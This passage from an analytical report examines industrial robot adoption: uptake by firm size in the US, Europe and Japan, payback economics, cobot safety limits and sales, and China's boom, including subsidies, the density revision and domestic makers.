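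The table groups the size classes in *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, which gives the official results of the same survey from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The last column is the number of companies multiplied by the share that used robots.

| Employees | US companies | Used robots, 2016–18 | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
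| 1–4 | 2,668,000 | 1.2% | 32,000 |
| 5–9 | 937,000 | 1.8% | 17,000 |
| 10–49 | 982,000 | 2.6% | 26,000 |
| 50–249 | 185,000 | 5.8% | 11,000 |
| 250–999 | 26,000 | 9.9% | 2,600 |
| 1,000 or more | 7,900 | 15.7% | 1,200 |

A company with at least 1,000 employees was 13 times as likely to use robots as one with fewer than five. But small companies are so numerous that more than half of the users had fewer than ten employees. Some of these small users may have had equipment that the IFR would not count, because the survey used a short, broad definition of a robot. Almost 16% of the companies with 1,000 or more employees said they didn't know whether they used robots.

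The share of workers at robot-using firms also exaggerates how many people work near a robot, because all employees of a company with 50 plants and one robot are counted. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, report that 9.8% of the individual plants surveyed in 2018 had robots. Those plants employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers, about half the share in the company survey. In 2019 the figures were 11.1% and 25.7%. The plant and company surveys define robots differently, and many single-plant companies that answered both gave inconsistent answers.

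In a sample of about 35,000 plants, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found robots in about 3% of plants with fewer than 20 workers, 8 to 9% of those with 20 to 99, 19 to 20% of those with 100 to 249, and 26 to 29% of larger ones. Plant age made little difference.

The 2022 Economic Census found robots in 6.4% of manufacturing plants, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on the federal data. The drop from the earlier survey probably reflects the addition of the smallest plants rather than factories scrapping robots, since the earlier survey went only to plants above a certain size, about a third of the total. The plants with robots employed a quarter of all manufacturing workers. Robots were present in 1.6% of plants with up to five workers and in 41% of plants with at least 1,000. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) describes these data as experimental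 and gives a response rate of 60%.

In Europe, robot use also rises with business size. In 2018, 5% of EU businesses with 10 to 49 employees used industrial or service robots, compared with 12% of those with 50 to 249 and 25% of larger ones, according to Eurostat figures in Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019). Spain had the highest overall share, at 11%. A table from Spain's statistics office, INE, gives 6.8%, 13.6% and 26.3% for the same three size classes.

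*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that about 1% of French manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms employed about 20% of the country's manufacturing workers. In Germany, only 1.55% of plants in all industries used robots in 2018, and a small number of those plants had most of the robots, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants* by Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier.

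Robots can also make firms larger, so firms with robots would tend to be larger even if size had no effect on adoption. In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that output rose by 20 to 25% within four years of adoption. But the firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise report that, in many age groups of American firms, users of advanced technologies were larger than other firms before those technologies arrived. So being larger probably does make firms more likely to adopt robots, which then help them grow further.

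### Robots per worker in 1980s Japan

Large plants would be more likely to have at least one robot even if robots were spread evenly across workers. Suppose every group of ten workers had the same independent 3% chance of having a robot. A plant with 400 workers has 40 such groups, so its chance of having at least one robot would be 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. The actual figure for plants with 250 or more workers was under 30%. Robots cluster in certain industries and plants, so 70% is not a realistic prediction. Still, a steep rise in the share of plants with robots as plant size increases doesn't prove that small plants have fewer robots per worker.

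*Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots* (Tani, 1987) estimated robots per worker in Japan by firm size. Small and medium-sized firms received 24.5% of robot shipments by value in 1984 and 1985, according to the Japanese robot makers' association. These firms had far more workers in total than large firms did, and Tani calculated that they had only 10.2% as many robots per worker.

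The calculation depends on how many robots small and medium-sized firms had bought in earlier years. There were no data on this, so Tani assumed that their share of shipments rose steadily from zero in 1977. If the share had instead been constant, they would have had 31% of the robots rather than 20%, but still only about 18% as many per worker as large firms. Tani's model also implied that factories with more than 1,000 workers had 57.4% of Japan's robots but only 14.3% of its manufacturing workers.

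Tani attributed almost three quarters of the gap to wages, because small Japanese factories paid much less and so saved less by replacing a worker. He attributed the rest to economies of scale in using robots, but he had no data on what robots cost plants of different sizes. The split therefore depends on his model of how strongly wages affect robot purchases.

American evidence on wages is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms using robots paid higher wages than other firms of similar size and age in the same industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slightly lower pay per worker at plants with robots, after allowing for differences such as investment and the share of production workers. The results may differ because a company's average includes engineers and managers who work away from its factories.

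### Why a robot pays back more slowly in a small plant

A small plant usually makes many different parts in short runs, and each changeover takes time and labor. It also tends to run fewer shifts. The invented example below compares the same $150,000 robot cell in different plants. Each hour it runs, the robot saves 48 minutes of labor at $30 an hour, or $24.

The large plant makes one part all year on two shifts, while the small plant runs one shift and makes 100 batches a year. Each changeover stops the cell for two hours and occupies a technician who costs $40 an hour. The small plant also introduces five new parts a year, each needing $1,500 of fixtures and programming.

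| | Large plant, two shifts | Large plant, one shift | Small plant, one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the robot works per year | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Labor saved | $96,000 | $48,000 | $43,200 |
| Upkeep | −$10,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Technician's time for changeovers | – | – | −$8,000 |
| Fixtures and programs for new parts | – | – | −$7,500 |
| **Net saving per year** | **$86,000** | **$43,000** | **$22,700** |
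| **Payback time** | **1.7 years** | **3.5 years** | **6.6 years** |

Losing the second shift doubles the payback time, and frequent changeovers nearly double it again, to 6.6 years. If the small plant also paid 20% less for the work the robot replaces, as Tani's argument suggests it might, the payback time would rise to almost 11 years. Even a free arm would cut the 6.6 years only to 4.4, because the arm is about a third of the cell's cost.

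One account of actual returns suggests, however, that a well-chosen robot project can pay off quickly in a medium-sized plant. *A Time to Act* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes an industry comment that puts the payback time at 1.2 to 2 years for companies with 150 to 200 people and 2 to 5 years for those with 200 to 500. The comment presumably covers only robots that companies chose to buy, and a company with 150 employees is larger than most manufacturers.

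The example also leaves out the cost of an engineer. A $100,000-a-year robot engineer costs $5,000 per cell at a plant with 20 robot cells, but a plant with one cell would spend more on the engineer than the robot saves. In *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, Kelley and Brooks studied a similar problem with programmable machine tools, using a 1987 sample of American metalworking and machinery plants. They argue that small plants have only a few engineers and managers, so time spent getting a new machine to work can delay customers' orders. A failed experiment can also threaten a small company's survival, while a large company can survive several.

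Kelley and Brooks found that small firms were more likely to adopt the machine tools if they had good connections to outside sources of expertise, such as equipment sellers, customers and trade associations. For robots, the most important source is often a system integrator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified "robot hubs", the quarter of US metropolitan and smaller urban areas with the most plants using robots, after adjusting for industry. Areas with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be hubs. Integrators may help nearby plants adopt robots, but they also have good reason to open offices where plants already use robots.

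Interviews support the explanation based on short production runs. In *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots*, Berger and Armstrong (2022) report that an MIT group visiting American manufacturers found few robots in small and medium-sized plants. Managers often had orders too small and varied to justify a robot, and could not be sure that the same work would continue long enough to pay for one. Sanneman and colleagues heard similar complaints in their European interviews.

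Surveys do not clearly show how many small firms would buy robots under better conditions. In the 2016–18 survey, half of the American firms without robots said the technology did not apply to their business, 7% said it was too expensive, and only 1% each mentioned a lack of capital or skilled people. Most of these firms were outside manufacturing. But even among manufacturers, 55% said in the survey for 2022 that robots were not applicable, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*. Some make products that robots cannot handle. Others may have rejected robots because of the cost of adapting them to their work, which the survey would also record as "not applicable".

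Among firms that considered robots applicable, about 19% of those with one to four employees used them, compared with 79% of those with at least 25,000. For specialised software, the shares were 78% and 92%. The wider gap for robots fits the idea that small firms find installation harder to afford, since software needs far less adaptation to a particular building and product. However, the figures for the largest firms are based on a few hundred answers, and a very large firm counts as a user even if it has only one robot.

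### How cobots work near people

Hand guiding was one of the two main ways that makers of cobots tried to make installation cheaper and easier. A worker moves the arm by hand to each position, rather than steering it with a handheld control, and presses a button to store the position. The worker then adds commands from a menu on a tablet, such as closing the gripper or waiting for a signal. A machinist can learn to program simple loading jobs this way in a few days.

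The second was to let the robot work without a fence, which saves money and floor space. A cobot measures the forces in its joints, usually from the motor currents or with dedicated sensors, and stops when it meets unexpected resistance. It also has rounded surfaces and moves slowly enough that a collision should not cause serious injury.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set limits on the force of collisions between collaborative robots and people, and the International Organization for Standardization included them in its 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main robot safety standard. The limits depend on the part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object) if the robot presses the person against something and 280 newtons if the person can move away.

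The specification treats the body as a spring. A collision is within the limit if the spring can absorb its energy before the force gets too high:

½ × μ × v² = F² / (2 × k), so v = F / √(μ × k)

Here *v* is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, *F* is the force limit, and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass *μ* is the product of the masses of the robot and the body part divided by their sum. The robot's mass in this formula is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load.

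If an arm has 16 kg of moving parts and carries a 5 kg load, its mass in the formula is half the moving mass plus the load, or 8 + 5 = 13 kg. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The effective mass is therefore 13 × 40 / 53 = 9.8 kg, and the highest speed is 280 / √(9.8 × 25,000), or about 0.57 metres a second. Industrial arms behind fences routinely move several times as fast. A heavier load lowers the limit, which is one reason cobots have mostly done light work.

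Limiting the arm's force is not enough if the tool or part is sharp. A force of 100 newtons through a sheet-metal edge 20 mm long and 0.5 mm thick produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, while the specification's limits for sustained pressure on the hand are between 190 and 300. A cobot that carries such a sheet, a knife or a welding torch may therefore need a fence or another safeguard. For this reason, the 2025 standard refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. Whoever builds the cell has to assess the arm, tool, part and surroundings together.

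A manufacturer can instead use a laser scanner that slows the robot when someone approaches and stops it if they come too close. The robot can then work at full speed while nobody is near. But the scanner adds to the cost, and the robot loses time whenever people walk past, so the scanner works best where people seldom need to enter the area.

### Cobot sales since 2008

Danish researchers founded Universal Robots in 2005 to make light robot arms that small companies could install themselves. The company sold its first robot in 2008 to Linatex, a Danish supplier of plastic and rubber parts, which used it to load machine tools. The American test-equipment maker Teradyne bought Universal Robots in 2015 for $285 million. Universal Robots had sold 50,000 collaborative robots by the end of 2020, but its revenue has stayed at roughly $300 million a year since 2021.

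Large companies were also early customers. In 2013, BMW used Universal Robots' arms to press insulation onto car doors at its plant in South Carolina. Cobot sales therefore do not measure adoption by small firms.

Rethink Robotics, founded in Boston in 2008 by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, aimed at factories that had never used robots. Its two-armed Baxter went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000, including cameras and software that ordinary workers could use. Springs in the joints made Baxter safe to touch but also slow and imprecise, and many went to universities instead of factories. A more precise one-armed model, Sawyer, followed in 2015, but sales remained too low, and the company closed in October 2018 after a planned acquisition fell through. A German automation group bought its technology. Baxter cost less than most industrial arms and was easier to program, but these advantages were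 not enough to create the market Rethink had expected.

The IFR has published cobot figures since 2017. The table shows rounded installation figures as first reported. The IFR later raised some of the early figures. The boundary between a cobot and a small conventional robot is not always clear.

| Year | Cobots installed | Share of all industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,000 | 3% |
| 2018 | 14,000 | 3% |
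| 2019 | 18,000 | 5% |
| 2020 | 22,000 | 6% |
| 2021 | 39,000 | 7.5% |
| 2022 | 55,000 | 10% |
| 2023 | 57,000 | 10.5% |

Cobot installations grew about fivefold in six years and accounted for about a third of the growth in all robot installations. But in 2023, 15 years after Universal Robots sold its first cobot, around 90% of new robots were still conventional. Some cobot buyers would otherwise have bought conventional robots, so cobots increased total robot adoption by less than the number sold.

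American surveys don't show a large rise in new users either. The Census Bureau (2025) found no significant change in the pace at which firms adopted robots between 2016 and 2022. In the survey for 2022, 1.3% of firms used robots in production, compared with about 2% in 2016–18. This is weak evidence of a decline, because changes in questions and methods can make survey rounds hard to compare (NCSES 2024). But a large increase among small firms should have been visible, since they make up nearly all the firms in the survey.

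### The work that easier programming left

Easier programming could make a large difference to the small plant in the payback example. Suppose a cobot cell costs $100,000 instead of $150,000, each changeover takes half an hour instead of two hours, and preparing the cell for a new part costs $500 instead of $1,500. The net saving rises to $37,300 a year and the payback time falls from 6.6 years to 2.7. But if the speed limit cuts the cobot's hourly output by a third, the saving falls to $21,700 and the payback time rises to 4.6 years.

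Cycle time matters less if the robot loads a machine that takes several minutes to cut each part, because the arm spends most of its time waiting. This makes machine loading a good job for a cobot. Cycle time matters much more in packing or assembly, where the arm's speed determines output.

Hand guiding also doesn't supply the robot with parts. A worker can teach a cobot in minutes to pick a bracket from a tray, but someone still has to fill the tray or buy a feeder. The gripper has to fit the bracket, and the next product may need a different gripper. Quick-change grippers and simple cameras reduce this work, but mostly for rigid parts.

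A small plant needs a reliable robot cell to gain the extra hours that make robots so profitable in a large one. If the cell can run unattended through the evening, the owner gets a second shift without hiring a second crew. But if it stops every half hour because a part is crooked or a metal chip has jammed the clamp, someone has to stay with it. A plant with only one cell has to bear that person's full wages, whereas a large plant can have one technician look after many cells.

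### Leasing and pay-per-use

Leasing lets a small manufacturer avoid paying for the whole robot cell at once. Japanese robot makers and insurance companies set up JAROL in 1980 to lease robots, mainly to small and medium-sized manufacturers. Tani estimated that in 1984 such manufacturers still had only a tenth to a fifth as many robots per worker as large ones, although the gap might have been wider without leasing.

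Leasing also doesn't make a poor investment profitable. At 10% interest, paying off a $150,000 cell over five years costs about $39,600 a year. The large plant in the example saves $86,000 a year and could easily afford this, but the small plant saves only $22,700 and would lose money every year, even with no down payment. The payment on the $100,000 cobot cell would be about $26,400 a year, which is worthwhile if the cobot works at full speed but not if it is a third slower.

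Pay-per-use contracts cover more than ordinary leases. The American company Formic, founded in 2020, designs and maintains the robot cell and charges the manufacturer for using it. The provider bears much of the risk that installation will take too long or that the cell will often break down. It can also employ engineers who serve many small plants, and move the arm to another customer when a contract ends. The fixtures and most of the engineering are harder to reuse, so the provider must recover their cost from the original customer.

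It is hard to tell how many manufacturers lease robots, because the US plant survey asked how many robots each plant operated, how many it had bought and how much it had spent on them, but not how many it leased. The survey of barriers suggests that a lack of capital alone keeps few firms from adopting robots, since only 1% of non-users mentioned it. Among firms that already used robots, 7% mentioned it, so leasing may do more to help existing users expand than to bring in new ones.

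## China's rapid adoption since 2013

China became the world's largest market for industrial robots in 2013, when its factories installed about 37,000. In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59% of the world total. Installations in all other countries combined were about the same in 2025 as in 2017, so nearly all the growth of the world market in those eight years came from China.

### Growth since 2005 compared with Japan's in the 1980s

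*The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) and *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024) reproduce the IFR's earlier figures for China. The table combines these with figures from later releases, including the IFR's *Record 1.7 million Robots Working in China's Factories* (2024) and *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The figures for other countries are the world total minus China's.

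| Year | Robots in use in China | Installed in China | Installed elsewhere | China's share of installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11,600 | 4,500 | 116,000 | 4% |
| 2010 | 52,300 | 15,000 | 106,000 | 12% |
| 2013 | about 133,000 | 36,600 | 141,000 | 21% |
| 2015 | 256,000 | 68,600 | 185,000 | 27% |
| 2016 | 349,000 | 96,500 | 207,000 | 32% |
| 2017 | 501,000 | 156,000 | 243,000 | 39% |
| 2018 | 649,000 | 154,000 | 268,000 | 36% |
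| 2019 | 783,000 | 140,000 | 241,000 | 37% |
| 2020 | 943,000 | 168,000 | 216,000 | 44% |
| 2021 | 1,198,000 | 268,000 | 249,000 | 52% |
| 2022 | 1,502,000 | 290,000 | 263,000 | 52% |
| 2023 | 1,755,000 | 276,000 | 265,000 | 51% |
| 2024 | 2,027,000 | 295,000 | 247,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | about 2,344,000 | 354,000 | 246,000 | 59% |

The stocks for 2013 and 2025 are estimates from the 12-year rule.

China's robot stock grew by 35% a year from 2005 to 2010, 37% from 2010 to 2015, 30% from 2015 to 2020 and 20% from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 it grew by about 16%. The stock took nearly four years to double to 2 million in 2024. The IFR's president said in 2025 that it had doubled within three years, from over 1 million in 2021, but it was already almost 1.2 million at the end of 2021.

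Japan's robot stock grew faster at first. In Tani's figures, it rose 46% a year, from 14,250 robots in 1980 to 93,000 in 1985. China took about six years to cover the same range and had roughly 97,000 robots at the end of 2012. But China's rapid growth lasted much longer. Japan's stock peaked in 1997 at less than five times its 1985 size, even with a wider definition of a robot. China's stock grew to 21 times its 2012 size in the following 12 years.

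China had far more factory workers than Japan, so it had far more room to add robots. Tani's figures imply that Japan had about 12 million manufacturing workers in 1985, and the IFR's latest figures imply about 122 million in China. If China's workforce was already that large in 2020, China only reached Japan's 1985 density of 75 robots per 10,000 workers that year.

### The density revision

For several years the IFR ranked China among the most automated countries. In 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in 2023 to take third place, despite having about 37 million manufacturing workers. Müller put it third again in 2025, with 567 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR then adopted updated employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which lowered China's robot density for the same year to 166 and its rank to 22nd.

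The number of robots had not changed. Dividing it by each density gives the workforce behind the two results.

| Figure for 2024 | Robots | Implied manufacturing workers | Robots per 10,000 workers | Compared with the United States (307) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,027,000 | 36 million | 567 | 85% higher |
| Revised | 2,027,000 | 122 million | 166 | 46% lower |

Earlier figures had shown signs of a problem. Cheng and colleagues put China's manufacturing workforce at 103 million in 2016, but the IFR's density for that year implies only 51 million. By 2024 the implied workforce had shrunk to 36 million. The old source probably covered only some kinds of employer and a declining share of workers. As a result, China's reported density rose almost twelvefold between 2015 and 2024, while its stock of robots rose only eightfold.

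The revision also changes how China's results compare with its policy targets. Made in China 2025, the national industrial strategy published in 2015, called for 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, and Ma reports a later target of 500 by 2025. On the old figures, China had 246 in 2020 and passed 500 a year early. With 122 million workers, it would have had about 77 in 2020, and the IFR's latest figure for 2025 is 193. The planners presumably had the old statistics in mind, so the lower figures don't show that the policy failed. But meeting the targets was weak evidence of how automated Chinese factories were.

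Other claims depend on the old workforce figure too. ChinaTalk's *China's Leap into Robotics for Industry* cites an estimate by the think tank ITIF that China had 12.5 times as many robots as its wages would predict. If ITIF used the IFR's density at the time, the corrected multiple would be just under four. That would still be a large gap, but China's large electronics and car industries could explain it much more easily.

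### Flat markets outside China

Installations outside China grew by more than 14% a year between 2013 and 2017. They peaked at 268,000 in 2018, dropped to 216,000 in 2020 and have stayed between 246,000 and 265,000 since. Installations have therefore been roughly flat for about eight years, and the small change between 2024 and 2025 was typical of this trend.

According to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, industrial robot installations rose by 12% in the United States and 15% in India in 2025. They fell by 11% in the European Union and also fell in Japan.

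Some goods that Japanese or German factories might have made with new robots probably came from China instead. To that extent, China's growth replaced robot purchases in other countries, so a flat market elsewhere doesn't prove that factories there have all the robots they can use.

The stock outside China is still growing, but more and more slowly. It grew 9% a year from 2016 to 2019 and 6% a year from 2019 to 2024, calculated by subtracting China from JARA's world totals. In 2025 it grew about 4%, to roughly 2.74 million robots. If installations stay flat, the stock will almost stop growing in 2029 under the 12-year rule.

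### Wages, workers and industries

Real wages in Chinese manufacturing rose by 9.7% a year between 2005 and 2016, according to Cheng and colleagues, a rate that doubles wages in seven and a half years. A factory owner who expects wages to keep rising this fast has reason to buy a robot even if it would not yet save money at current wages.

China's working-age population began to shrink in 2015. But manufacturing employment rose from 62 million to 103 million between 2005 and 2016 as people moved from the countryside to the cities. So any worker shortage in those years could have affected factories mainly by raising wages and making it harder to keep staff.

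Labor still cost only about $3.30 an hour in 2015, but figures from Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, suggest that automation could pay for itself anyway. Cheng and colleagues quote a newspaper report that companies applying for the city's automation subsidy had invested over 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs. They therefore spent about 141,000 yuan, or $22,000, per job cut, which is the cost of roughly 6,700 hours of labor, or about three years of one person's work. City officials were promoting the programme, so the figures may be too favorable. If they are roughly right, Chinese factories were automating jobs for much less than the cost of a typical Western robot cell.

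Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong and the inland province of Hubei, of which 8.6% used robots in 2015. Among firms in the same province and industry with similar numbers of workers and similar capital per worker, those with wages one standard deviation higher were 3.1 percentage points more likely to use robots. Firms with voluntary turnover one standard deviation higher were 2.7 points more likely to use them. On average, 31% of the workforce left voluntarily each year. These are correlations from a single year, and robots could themselves raise average pay if they replace the lowest-paid workers, but the results are consistent with the idea that high wages and turnover encouraged automation.

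China also had the industries that use the most robots. It has made more cars than the United States and Japan combined since 2009, and Cheng and colleagues put its share of the world's computers and electronics at over 70%. From 2019 to 2024, robot installations grew 16% a year in electronics and 13% in car making. Together, the two industries accounted for about 45% of the growth in the Chinese market.

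| Customer industry in China | Installed in 2023 | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Chinese makers' share, 2023 | Chinese makers' share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 77,500 | 83,000 | 96,400 | 54% | 59% |
| Cars | 64,900 | 57,200 | 78,900 | 22% | 31% |
| Metal and machinery | 41,600 | 54,600 | 78,700 | 85% | 90% |
| Food and drink | 4,800 | 8,900 | 5,600 | – | 80% |
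| All industries | 276,000 | 295,000 | 354,000 | 47% | 57% |

The three largest industries account for the whole increase in 2025. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links the 38% rise in car makers' robot purchases to investment in electric vehicles. That investment explains the 2025 rebound better than the long-term rise in robot purchases, because car makers' purchases had fallen 12% in each of the two previous years and in 2025 were only about 7% above their 2022 level.

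### National plans and local subsidies

China's robot boom began before the national robotics strategy launched ten years ago, which the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits for the country's success. China was already the largest market two years before Made in China 2025, and its stock of robots grew faster in percentage terms before 2015 than after. Growth rates usually fall as a stock gets larger, so the strategy may still have kept growth higher than it would otherwise have been.

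City governments provided most of the subsidy money for robot buyers. Ma searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 244 municipal policies that subsidised the purchase or lease of robots. Two cities had such a policy in 2014, but 93 did by 2023, almost a third of all cities. The subsidies typically covered 5 to 30% of the cost and averaged 17.5%, and 85% had no restrictions on the buyer's size or qualifications. Around 43% applied only to locally made robots, and another 28% offered larger subsidies for them.

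Ma estimated the effects by comparing 63 cities that had introduced subsidies by 2020 with 219 that had not. Richer cities with more industry were more likely to offer subsidies, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Ma therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the cities without subsidies so that their average follows the same trend as the subsidised cities before the subsidies began. The estimated effect is how far the two groups diverge afterwards.

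After a subsidy began, robotics patent applications rose by 13.6% and the number of robot-making firms by 29.5%. Large industrial companies increased their revenue by 7.8% and their employment by 5.8%. But 14% fewer manufacturing firms opened, which Ma attributes to large companies gaining the most from cheaper robots and crowding out newcomers.

Ma had no figures on robots by city, so none of this directly measures robot use. Ma infers that use increased from local patents and new robot companies, reasoning that extra demand would show up there because so many subsidies favored local robots. But subsidies that favor local robots would attract robot makers to a city even if its factories only switched from other suppliers. The study is therefore better evidence that subsidies built up local robot industries than that they increased the number of robots in use.

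A 17.5% subsidy for every buyer would raise the number of robots by about a third, based on the price elasticity that Adachi and colleagues found in Japan, or by about half, based on Ma's own model. These estimates are rough, but China's stock rose almost eightfold between 2015 and 2024, so even a universal subsidy would explain only a small part of the growth. At least early on, most robot users didn't receive a subsidy. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 15% had received one in 2015, or about 14 firms out of 96.

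Political connections may have mattered in other ways. After controlling for the other factors, firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots, although they did not spend noticeably more on machinery in general. State-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to use robots than private ones.

Some of the public money was probably wasted. In Ma's model, a 20% subsidy raises output by 1.2% but lowers productivity by 2.4%, because companies with easy access to credit automate too much relative to other companies. Subsidies of up to 10% leave the country slightly better off, while those above 20% leave it worse off. These results depend on the model's assumptions about credit, which the city data do not test directly.

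Robot makers also came to rely on subsidies. The number of registered Chinese companies with "robotics" in their names grew from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, and subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of four listed robot companies in 2016. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared listed companies that the strategy targeted with other listed companies, before and after 2015. The targeted companies seem to have received more subsidies for innovation, but there was little evidence that they became more productive or more profitable. According to a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, they were already ahead before the policy, so their later success alone would be poor evidence that it worked. The strategy covered ten sectors, so the results for robotics could differ from the average.

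### The rise of Chinese robot makers

Foreign brands supplied most of the robots during China's fastest growth. Chinese makers' share of the domestic market stayed around 28% for about a decade, then rose to 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, before slipping to 55% in 2025. Robots that foreign companies build in China count as foreign, so the share of robots made in the country is higher.

| Year | Robots from Chinese makers | Robots from foreign makers |
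|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 106,000 | 185,000 |
| 2023 | 131,000 | 146,000 |
| 2024 | 170,000 | 125,000 |
| 2025 | 195,000 | 159,000 |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from the growth rates the IFR published a year later. Between 2022 and 2024, Chinese makers' sales rose by about 64,000 robots while foreign makers' fell by about 60,000, so cheaper domestic robots mostly replaced foreign ones instead of enlarging the market. The small drop in the Chinese share in 2025 probably reflects the recovery in car making, where foreign brands are strongest.

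Chinese robot makers opened some new markets. They supplied all 5,700 robots that Chinese textile, leather and clothing factories installed in 2024, which was 95% of the world total for that industry. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Xinhua that Chinese companies had learned to make robots "just fit for the purpose". But textiles, food and wood products together accounted for only 6% of China's installations in 2024, and food makers' purchases fell by 37% the following year.

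Low prices came too late to be a main cause of the boom, though they may matter more in future. Rising wages and the growth of car and electronics production fit its timing better. Subsidies probably sped it up somewhat, but had more effect on who supplied the robots.

### The plan for 2026 to 2030

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robots at the centre of industrial policy. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) says the plan aims to direct AI research towards physical applications. The plan also emphasises technological self-reliance and modernising older industries. Cities are again adding their own money, with Shanghai offering up to 50 million yuan ($7 million) per project, according to Yicai Global's *Financing, Subsidies Quietly Fuel Yangtze River Delta's Robotics Boom*.

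MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes most of the robots now in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines, which are very different from the robots in the plan. China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, around 90% of the world total, and many went to laboratories and training centres.

The IFR's forecast of 5 to 10% annual growth in China implies between 430,000 and 518,000 installations there in 2029. The IFR expects 806,000 worldwide that year, which leaves 288,000 to 376,000 for other countries. Installations in those countries would have to grow by 4 to 11% a year, after eight years without growth. If they stayed flat, the world total in 2029 would be between 676,000 and 764,000.

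China's stock of robots could keep growing for years even if annual installations stopped rising. At 354,000 installations a year, and assuming each robot stays in service for 12 years, the stock would reach about 4.2 million in 2036. With today's workforce, that would be around 350 robots per 10,000 workers, still below Germany's current ratio.

### What other countries could repeat

Subsidies may affect only the timing of companies' robot purchases. Britain's generous tax deduction for investment ended in early 2023. Robot installations there reached a record 3,800 that year and fell to 2,500 in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), which calls the record a one-off peak. In China, by contrast, cities kept adding subsidies for a decade while wages and production were rising quickly.

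A country also doesn't need its own robot makers to start adopting robots, since China relied mainly on foreign brands until about 2022. China's size and industries are much harder to copy. India is the most plausible candidate to repeat China's growth. Its installations in 2025 were between China's levels of 2005 and 2010, and its recent growth rate matches China's in that period. If India followed the same path, it would reach China's current level of annual installations around 2040. To do so, it would probably need to build car and electronics industries on a scale similar to China's.

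A new kind of robot could benefit from China's component suppliers, its engineers and its local governments' willingness to pay. But industrial robots had been in use for about 50 years when China's boom began, so Chinese factories could copy welding and handling cells that already worked elsewhere. Even then, the stock of robots took a little over two years to double. If a new kind of robot had no such proven uses, companies would first have to find some, and China's growth rate is weak evidence of how long that would take.

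## Robot makers and how fast they can raise output

Robot makers more than doubled their yearly output between 2012 and 2018. Shortages of parts delayed deliveries in some boom years, but for much of the time since 2018 the largest maker, Fanuc, has had the factory capacity to build more robots than it sold. Over longer periods, demand seems to have limited output more than capacity did.

### From gears to working cells

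Each joint of a robot arm has an electric motor and a precision gear that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The gear must have almost no play, because the length of the arm magnifies any error. One sixtieth of a degree of play at the base moves a tool two metres away by about 0.6 mm. Few companies can make such gears in large numbers, so gear production is probably the most concentrated step in the supply chain.

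Large robots rely on cycloidal gears, in which a disc with a wavy edge rolls inside a ring of pins. These gears are durable and withstand very heavy loads, according to messe.tv's *Nabtesco*, a trade-fair report. Small robots mostly use strain wave gears, in which a thin toothed cup flexes as it turns. The Japanese company Nabtesco claims over 60% of the market for industrial robot gears. In *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an undated interview by Japan's space agency, JAXA, the maker of the Harmonic Drive, the best-known strain wave gear, claims 30 to 40% of the world market in industrial robots. Together these shares would leave at most 10% for everyone else, including Chinese makers such as Laifual, so the two companies probably define the market differently. Both claims still suggest that a problem at one or two suppliers could hold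 up many robot makers.

A robot's motors need sensors that measure their position, amplifiers that supply their current, and a controller that coordinates them. Fanuc makes all of these itself, at several sites in Japan. Yaskawa, another large Japanese maker, also produces its own motors and drives, while many smaller robot makers buy them. Making parts in-house protects a company from shortages at other firms, but the company then has to expand several factories to build more robots.

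Assembly is easier to automate. At Fanuc's parts plant near Mount Tsukuba, driverless vehicles carry robot components between machining, finishing and inspection, and a conveyor takes them to the robot factory next door, according to Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*.

The last step, integration, is the least concentrated. Most system integrators are small firms that serve one region or industry, and each cell needs its own engineering. In the *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, Müller (2025) calls integrators "quite often the bottleneck", especially for smaller manufacturers. To raise output, a gear maker can add machines and shifts, but an integrator has to find and train people who understand both robots and the customer's process.

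### The largest makers and their owners

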